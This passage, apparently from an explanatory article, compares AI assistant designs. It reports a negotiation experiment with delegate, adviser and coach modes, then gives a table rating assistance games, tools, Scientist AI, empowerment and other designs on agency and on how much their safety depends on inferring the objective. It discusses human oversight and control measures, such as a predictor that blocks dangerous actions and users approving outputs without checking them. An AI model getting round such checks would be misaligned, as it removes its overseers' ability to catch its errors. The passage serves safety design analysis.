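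Zhu, Thain and colleagues think that the delegate did better because nobody altered its proposals. It suggested larger and less even trades that benefited both sides. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged only 71 per cent of the time, and those who consulted the coach usually kept the offer they had drafted. People who made their own proposals in delegate games also seemed to gain from other players' better offers. They earned 0.218 on average, against 0.179 without help, but this difference was not significant after correction either. These players had chosen to make their own offers, so they may have earned more because they were better at the game.

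Many participants who chose the adviser mentioned control, and one liked having good suggestions while staying in charge. The instructions deliberately did not tell participants how well the model played, so reluctance to delegate was reasonable. Each person used each kind of help in only one game, so they had little time to learn whether they could trust it.

The experiment shows one possible drawback of keeping the human in charge, but it doesn't test the main reason for doing so, which is that the user can catch the model's wrong inferences about the objective. The model was told what each chip was worth to its user, so it did not have to infer the objective. If it had been wrong about the chips' values, the delegate would have made trades based on the error, while users of the adviser could have corrected it.

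### The designs on two axes

The table compares the designs by how much they plan and act, and by how much their safety depends on inferring the objective correctly. The ratings are rough and assume that each design works as intended.

| Design | How much it plans and acts | How much safety depends on inferring the objective | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Plans over a long horizon and acts directly | Heavily, since even its deference depends on its beliefs about θ | Little, if the inference is right |
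| Tool or question-answering system | May plan a lot, but leaves the action to the human | Little, as long as people can check the answer | Speed, and plans too complex to check |
| Approval-directed agent | Acts directly, but looks ahead only as far as the human would | Moderately, since it must predict ratings | Good actions that the human would not recognize |
| Scientist AI | Predicts, and at most blocks the actions of others | Little, but it needs a definition of harm and accurate probabilities | Direct help, and some harmless actions that it blocks |
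| Empowerment | Plans over a long horizon and acts directly | Little for a particular goal, but heavily on whether more influence is good | Speed when the goal is clear |
| Adviser or coach | Plans, but the human makes the move | Little, if the human notices mistakes | Good proposals that the human changes or ignores |
| Delegate | Plans and acts for one turn at a time | Heavily, unless the user states the objective | The chance to veto a move |

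Designing an assistant to empower the user reduces its need to infer the user's goal but doesn't make it less agentic, so the two properties are separate. Tools reduce both, but only by making safety depend on the user's attention. If users approve whatever appears on the screen, a tool is in effect a slower agent, and an error in its objective does as much damage as it would in an agent.

Designers can also combine these approaches. An assistant could solve an assistance game but be allowed only to make suggestions, as in the safest version of the doorman problem, or it could act directly while a separate predictor blocks actions that seem too dangerous. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. In their grid, such an assistant could work toward the most likely goal when the evidence is clear, and switch to giving the human more room when they get stuck.
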